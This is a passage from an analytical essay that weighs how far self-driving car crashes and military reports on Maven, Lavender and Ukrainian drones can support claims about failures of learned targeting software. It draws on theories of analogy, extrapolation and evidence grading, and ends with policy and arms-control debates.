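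A loose application of GRADE to weapons would lower the rating of a crash investigation because it is about cars, but might still rank it above a news story with one unnamed source. Some military evidence would also be marked down. Ukrainian hit rates come from a real war, but they measure whether a drone reached the object its pilot chose, not whether that object was the right one. Medical researchers call such a substitute measure a surrogate outcome. Guyatt and colleagues consider surrogates the most worrying kind of mismatch because a treatment that improves bone density, for example, may not prevent fractures.

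A report on an old version of a technology is also weaker evidence about the current one. Glucose monitors change so quickly that guideline writers must either exclude studies of obsolete devices or include them at lower certainty. Anyone citing a 2017 figure for Maven or a 2018 self-driving crash has the same choice.

GRADE relies on judgement instead of explicit probabilities. Guyatt and colleagues say reviewers could quantify how well a surrogate predicts the real outcome, but think this would add little rigour. That is a reasonable objection to likelihood ratios built on guesses, but GRADE's levels would not have shown that better crash data can hardly improve the driving evidence.

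### What makes an analogy good

The driving ratio depends on the assumed probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to think that faults in cars and faults in weapons tend to occur together. A long list of similarities between them is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites Thomas Reid, an 18th-century philosopher who thought other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid's list doesn't show that any of these similarities produces life.

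In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good scientific analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the cases must not be known to differ in anything essential. These requirements are too strict for some successful analogies. Benjamin Franklin knew that lightning shared a dozen properties with laboratory electricity, and he predicted from this that metal points would attract lightning, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction.

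Paul Bartha proposed a more flexible test in 2010. It requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

The evidence from cars must link training on examples to failure in unfamiliar scenes, and the best-known crashes establish that link less firmly than people often assume. The public record doesn't show that the perception software in the Tempe crash was learned, and redactions hide much of the relevant detail about Cruise. An argument from these crashes can therefore fail even if cars do resemble weapons.

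Some differences between self-driving cars and targeting software strengthen the conclusion about targeting software. Enemies try to deceive targeting software, while other drivers rarely try to deceive cars, and this makes failures in war more likely. Similarly, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and although that made it less like those lakes than it is now, life was more likely then because cold is an obstacle to it.

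John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* largely accepts this but argues that simple models of analogical reasoning are still useful. One of its examples is spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills human motor neurons. Mice do not develop it naturally because they lack the human backup gene, so researchers delete one copy of the corresponding mouse gene and alter the other to resemble the human backup. The altered mice develop the disease, and work on them has helped produce treatments for people. Engineers could try something similar by retraining a driving network on aerial pictures of vehicles and testing it in snow.

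The same paper uses two coins to show why a calculation can't justify its own assumptions. Someone tosses a coin, then puts a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes if it lands heads, or a coin biased towards tails in each if it lands tails. A head from the coin in one box is then evidence about the coin in the other, but only because of how the person filled the boxes. Crowther and colleagues raise this kind of objection to the black-hole research in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018). They argue that laboratory results can confirm nothing about real black holes without prior evidence that the laboratory systems and black holes belong to the same class.

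### The extrapolator's circle

If people must first show that cars and weapons fail in the same way, they seem to need the same facts about weapons that they hoped to learn from cars. Once they had those facts, they could ignore the cars. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to cause cancer in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could not ethically give people aflatoxin to find out, so they needed to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

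Researchers determined that rats were a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on humans without tracing the whole process in humans. As Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, they compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the kind of mutation seen in rats.

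Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the case they can study, then compare it with the target case at the few points where the two are most likely to differ. The best point to compare is a late stage that every effect must pass through. If the process looks the same there, any earlier differences have not blocked the effect.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out a limit to this answer. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin and developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is harder. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, but people elsewhere may use them for fishing, and statistics from a place without nets can't reveal this. Khosrowi suggests asking the people who live there. Their answers may be unreliable,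 but they can reveal an important difference before anyone runs the whole programme.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, adds that knowing a cause works in the new case doesn't show how it works, since different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A car and a drone might both fail in snow but for different reasons, so a repair that helped one might not help the other.

### Military reports as checks

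Patchy military reports can serve as the kind of check that Steel describes. When a learned recognition system fails after a change of scene, a program trained on images gives a wrong label or none, and a person or machine acts on the result. Cars and weapons differ in their training images, their scenes and what happens after the label. But a change of scene can cause a recognition failure only by affecting the program's output, so the output is a good place to compare them.

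The reports that Maven's scores fell in Ukrainian snow and recovered after retraining concern this stage. They can serve as checks without a precise accuracy figure, as long as they are right that the output got worse when the scene changed and better when developers added suitable images. The Air Force general's talk is a check on whether a military program's confidence falls along with its accuracy, and in the test he described, confidence stayed high.

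Suppose such a check persuades someone to lower the probability that cars have the fault, if H is false, from 0.4 to 0.2. The likelihood ratio for the crash evidence then rises from 1.9 to 3.3. But if the same report has already contributed its own ratio of 2.3, multiplying 3.3 by 2.3 would count the report twice. A single calculation would have to cover both of its effects.

The argument is still partly circular. A report that military labels get worse in snow is already direct evidence for H, and if we had a complete set of such reports, the self-driving crashes would add nothing. The available reports cover only a few programs and a few changes of scene, which may be enough to show that the analogy is reasonable but not enough to replace it.

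Operators' checks can also weaken the analogy between driving and targeting. Some Maven operators switched off algorithms that were performing badly, which a passenger in a driverless taxi can't do in the same way. Driving evidence may therefore be a good guide to wrong labels but a poor guide to the harm they cause. A system that scores people from phone records works differently from the first step, so no report about image recognition can make driving a good comparison for it.

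Weapons that no force has yet used have no failures to compare, so Khosrowi's advice about asking people becomes more relevant. Developers who can't disclose accuracy may still be able to say which terrain and seasons their training images cover. Khosrowi recommends consulting several sources, considering their incentives, and asking people about others' behaviour instead of their own. In the arms industry that last precaution could backfire, because a developer may be too eager to describe a competitor's weaknesses.

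## Which claims can each body of evidence support?

Project Maven, Ukrainian drones, Lavender and self-driving cars all use learned software, or reportedly do. But the software does different jobs, and outsiders can check some of its results much better than others.

| Evidence | Learned task | Human step before harm | Who established the ground truth | Has anyone traced a perception error to a harm? |
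|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finding and classifying objects in drone and satellite images | An analyst reviews the detection and a commander approves the strike | Military testers and their contractors, who publish no results | No |
| Ukrainian terminal guidance | Following a chosen object and, in some drones, recognising types of object | A pilot usually picks or confirms the target | Mostly the units and manufacturers that report the hits | No |
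| Lavender | Reportedly, scoring people by their likeness to known militants | Reportedly, an officer checks that the person is a man, and others estimate civilian harm | Israeli intelligence staff, working from files | No. It reportedly scores records, not images, and nobody has publicly traced a particular strike to a wrong score |
| Automated driving | Detecting and classifying road users and predicting their movements | None in a driverless taxi; a test operator in Uber's car | Federal investigators and hired engineers, using logs and video | Partly, in Tempe and San Francisco |

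A "no" in the last column means only that nobody has published such a case. The militaries hold the logs, so cases may exist that outsiders don't know about.

### Learned targeting is in operational use

Military sources alone establish that armed forces use AI in targeting, and much of the evidence is official. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a status that helps secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper confirming that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", though he named none. It also cites Ukraine's deputy defence minister, who said in 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000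 video streams from the front each month to identify targets and put them on a map. Israel's use is disputed. Its military denies using AI to identify militants, but one of its officers had described such a system in a public lecture.

However, a strike may count as a "use" of Maven because planners worked on its map, even if no recognition model examined the target. Semafor noted in its reporting on Minab that the military mostly designs AI to help identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file. The Minab compound was a fixed target already on file. The 13,500 strikes are therefore closer to an upper limit on the number in which learned recognition mattered, and the true number could be far lower. Chatham House also judged in March that the extent of Maven's role in Iran was unclear.

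### Recognition gets worse in unfamiliar conditions

The Maven reports support the claim that unfamiliar scenes can make learned perception fail, and they do so more directly than the self-driving crashes that writers often cite. Maven's scores reportedly fell in jungle and snow, and began to recover after developers retrained the models on pictures from Ukraine. The Tempe and Cruise crashes are weaker evidence because the public record doesn't show whether an unfamiliar scene made learned perception fail in either one.

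The driving record is better evidence that developers fail to foresee some problems. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, writes that developers had anticipated only the two rarest of her four crash categories, missed detections and planning mistakes. She says the other two, which make up 83% of the crashes she counted, emerged only after companies put cars on real streets. She probably overstates this, since by 2018 Uber's engineers had built in a pause before emergency braking because they worried about false detections. But Uber was already testing on public roads by then, so its engineers may have learned about the problem there, which would support her main point.

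Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". The Maven figures support a weaker claim about unfamiliar conditions, because the models reportedly still succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines. A drop of more than half is serious for a weapon, but an operator who knows about it can plan around it.

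Self-driving crashes also can't show how well recognition works against an enemy who hides from it, but military reports can offer some evidence. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### A particular perception error led to a particular harm

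Only the driving record comes close to supporting this claim. Investigators could trace how wrong labels led to late braking in Tempe, and could connect the dragging in San Francisco to a wrong estimate of the woman's position. But rules written by engineers also contributed to both crashes, and the software that mislabelled the woman in Tempe may not have been learned.

None of the military cases has a comparable chain of evidence. The Lancet that hit a debris pile had no published log, and the best-supported cause of the Minab strike is a database entry that people failed to correct. The most informative Maven case is a strike in which the software seems to have been right.

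*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He later said they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

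If this account is right, Maven's recognition model correctly detected a vehicle that the analysts had missed. Both a test and a comparison with the analysts would have counted this as a success. The commander made the mistake of judging the people in the vehicle to be a threat. Still, the men might not have been attacked if the software had missed the vehicle too. The strike may therefore count as a learned targeting failure in the broad sense, because the software's output led a force to attack the wrong people, but it was not a perception error. Waymo's school-bus violations were probably similar, in that the car detected the bus but then made the wrong decision about it.

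A force that improves recall will find more vehicles near a raid, including more civilian ones. Unless it also improves its rules for deciding which vehicles to attack, it could carry out more wrong strikes even as its accuracy figures improve.

### Errors occur at a known rate

Waymo's crashes per mile measure the safety of the whole service, and the military percentages measure a mix of things under unpublished conditions, so neither record supports this claim for recognition.

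Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), an article in The Intercept, measures harm instead of accuracy. US forces introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and Airwars supplied the article with its records of alleged US strikes there in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures in the first, second and fourth rows of the table, and the third row follows from the first two.

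| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The shares in the last row correspond to about 9 strikes with civilian casualties before Maven and at least 31 after. With so few such strikes, the difference between the shares could easily be due to chance.

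A policy change could also explain any real increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement of near certainty before a strike. The Intercept article acknowledges that other factors contributed, and says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

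The figures support the narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, which is a useful answer to officials who promised it would. They are not evidence that Maven increased harm, though readers could easily take the article's headline to mean that it did.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it doesn't assess the effects of operations that involve them. Where a military has made no such assessment, the error rate is missing because nobody has calculated it, not because it is secret.

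### People approve recommendations with too little checking

The military reports are the better evidence for this claim. An Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, and officials involved in the Minab review said some staff had trusted Maven too much. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have "exceedingly small" windows to review the intelligence behind a target.

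Self-driving crashes are only partly comparable to targeting failures because the human's role differs. Uber's test operator in Tempe was streaming a television show when she should have been watching the road. She was supervising a car that was already driving itself, whereas a targeting officer has to approve a recommendation before anything happens. The main danger is boredom for the operator and haste for the officer, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Crashes of driverless taxis are even less comparable on this point, since those cars have no operator on board.

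Official assurances are consistent with the reports. According to Chatham House, Cooper said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. That assurance would hold even if an officer took only 20 seconds to approve a target.

Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, goes further and argues that investigators may not be able to separate human error from the software, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence. On this view, the legal duty to verify a target should include ensuring that the system is accurate and reliable. The argument is persuasive, and it complicates the claim about checking. If the screen already identifies a building as a naval facility, a reviewer who looks at it for ten minutes may do no better than one who looks for 20 seconds.

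The public evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that people checked very little than to the claim that more checking would have prevented the wrong strikes. The second claim needs to be tested, which would not be hard. A commander could add known false targets to an exercise, vary the time reviewers have, and count how many of the false targets they reject. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. No military has published results from such a test on Maven or Lavender.

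Overloaded crews made fatal mistakes long before machine learning. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

### Software that scores people marks the wrong ones

Only the Lavender reports bear on this claim, and they support a modest version of it. Any program that sorts a whole population by resemblance to known militants will mark some civilians, and the army's check reportedly found that about 10% of the marks were wrong. If the officers' account is right, Lavender marked people who were not militants, and the army knew it. The number of non-militants it marked is much less certain, and the military denies having such a system.

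Mistranslation is another possible source of error. Khlaaf and West write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the Israeli military also uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and that such models are notably less accurate in Arabic. A mistranslated call could feed into a system like Lavender. They say only that this may happen, and they don't trace any score to a bad translation. A reviewer would find such an error hard to catch because the incorrect text would still read fluently.

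Driving has no counterpart to the task of identifying members of an armed group. A self-driving car has to determine whether someone is a pedestrian and where they are heading, but not who they are. Cameras and lidar can establish both, but membership of an armed group is not visible, and people may disagree about what it means.

The driving task most like inferring whether a man is a militant is predicting where a pedestrian will go, since both concern something the system can't observe when it makes the prediction. But developers can check a forecast of movement within seconds, and they can collect millions of such checks. They get very few for a program that infers membership, because the army may never find out whether a man it killed was a militant. If staff then record him as one because Lavender classified him as one, his phone records could enter the training data as a confirmed example.

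A closer civilian analogue is software that scores people for benefit fraud or risk of reoffending. It also infers a hidden fact from records, and its developers also struggle to identify who was wrongly marked. But a person who loses a benefit can usually appeal. *From Democracies to Autocracies* observes that Lavender lets operators defer to the system, which limits meaningful chances to contest its output. The people it marks have even less chance to contest it, since they don't know they have been scored.

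### How old is the evidence?

Most of the best-known figures describe software that its developers have since replaced. The Tempe crash happened in 2018, and the Air Force reported its 25% figure in 2021. Cummings's crash counts and the Cruise crash date from 2023. Maven's 60% figure, which Bloomberg published in February 2024, probably also dates from 2023. Lavender's 10% figure comes from the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

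The March 2026 article that quoted Matviyuk, which Air Force Times also carried, reports in the present tense that Maven "can correctly identify objects at roughly 60% accuracy", but that figure was already at least two years old. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2023, and developers have trained Maven's models on many more images, so the models are probably now more than 60% accurate in terrain covered by their training data. It is harder to guess how much they have improved in other terrain, because nobody has published a recent test there.

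Cummings's evidence on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, became outdated even faster. She cites a best result of 53% on spatial reasoning tasks for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which several generations of models have followed. Her warning against putting such models in weapons may still be right, but this figure is weak evidence about the language models in the Maven Smart System, and those models don't steer missiles in any case.

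Some claims are more likely than others to remain accurate after the software changes. One round of retraining can make an error rate out of date. A software change can also remove a particular fault, as when Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history. Claims about a general mechanism, such as worse recognition in unfamiliar scenes, stay accurate longer because the mechanism follows from how developers train the models. Claims about the institutional failures at Minab don't depend on the version of the model.

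But even institutions can change quickly. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September 2026 that Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could fix the fault that let an old database entry through, but they could also create a new one if reviewers come to trust the AI check as much as some of them reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations.

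US rules keep the driving record more current than the military one. NHTSA opened its latest Waymo inquiry in November 2026 and can demand data on cars that are carrying passengers now. The military record depends on leaks, books and official talks, which tend to arrive years late, as Maven's role in Barisha did. But the new Waymo inquiry concerns a driving decision more than perception. Investigators have reconstructed perception in most detail for Uber's and Cruise's driving systems, neither of which still operates.

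### Which evidence should count?

Cummings argues that policymakers need the driving data because militaries don't share their performance problems. Her best argument is that a car company must report a crash even if the report embarrasses it, while an armed force chooses what to disclose. This argument still holds for any claim that requires a log, such as one tracing a perception error to a harm. It is weaker for claims about operational use and unfamiliar conditions, for which military sources have now supplied direct evidence.

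Khlaaf and West base their argument on Gaza instead. They see a trend of "fielding undertested AI systems" to recommend targets, despite evidence of inaccuracy and known ways of failing. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf, who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also questioned the safety and reliability of the tools used in Iran. This kind of evidence is useful because it includes things that don't occur on roads, such as intercepted calls, disputed identities and commanders who want more targets. Its weakness is that "undertested" is partly an inference, because outsiders can't see most of the tests. The Israeli army reportedly did check a sample of Lavender's output, but the problem was how it used the result.

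A lawyer can argue that a strike violated the laws of war without knowing which component failed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), for example, treats the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all the feasible precautions those laws require. That argument doesn't depend on whether a model misread an image, so it is little help to an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure.

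The evidence from Gaza and Iran may reveal little about autonomous weapons, because Lavender and the Maven Smart System are decision-support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"*, by Nathan Wood and colleagues, argues that criticisms of one type of military system don't always transfer to another. With decision-support systems, a central worry is that people will hand over moral and legal judgements to software. With drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, the worries are mostly about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets.

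This warning is fair, but it applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence program and a program that nominates targets may make the same mistakes and differ in what people do with the output. Likewise, if developers moved a recognition model from an analyst's screen to a drone, it would probably still mislabel things in snow, and nobody would be there to switch it off. The evidence about hasty reviewers would no longer apply directly, because there would be no reviewer, although a commander could still trust the weapon too much before launching it. So the reports about Maven's recognition are relevant to autonomous weapons, while those about Lavender's 20-second checks mostly are not.

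The distinction also matters for diplomacy because the UN conference in November concerned autonomous weapons, and Maven and Lavender fall outside that category as long as a person approves each strike, even if that person checks very little. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding.

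The dispute in Geneva was mainly about whether to adopt binding rules, not about evidence of failures. Russia contended that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the US preferred voluntary norms. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". A demand for human control doesn't depend on a particular error rate, so better data on cars or weapons might not have changed these positions much.

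Reports about decision-support systems fit better in a wider UN discussion of military AI, which a General Assembly resolution encouraged in December 2025. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on the subject.

Another view is that published military tests would be better evidence than either military reports or self-driving crashes. Cummings relies on evidence from cars, but she also wants physical test ranges, shared protocols and "meaningful human certification" of military AI. Testers can establish the ground truth before they start, count every attempt and change one condition at a time, so tests could supply the error rates that both records lack.

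The figures manufacturers publish now are much less useful. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. They calculate that this would amount to less than ten hours of film and question whether it is enough. That comparison may understate the value of the data, because 800,000 pictures from many different scenes would be far more varied than ten hours of continuous video. But the amount of training data can't show how often the missile picks the wrong vehicle, which a test with decoys and civilian lorries could measure.

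The main objection to publishing results is that enemies would read them. An enemy who read that a model fails in snow would know when to move its tanks. That is a good reason to withhold some details of current models, but a weaker one for retired versions, and a military could still show full results to an auditor with security clearance. Staffing is another obstacle. Cummings says the US government has significantly reduced its workforce for testing and evaluating AI.

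Tests would also miss some failures, because a test range can't fully reproduce a war, just as a test track can't fully reproduce San Francisco. Checking results after operations, as Lewis proposes, would help catch those failures. Hudson complains in a commentary that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would give military AI something like the crash investigations that made the driving cases useful as evidence.
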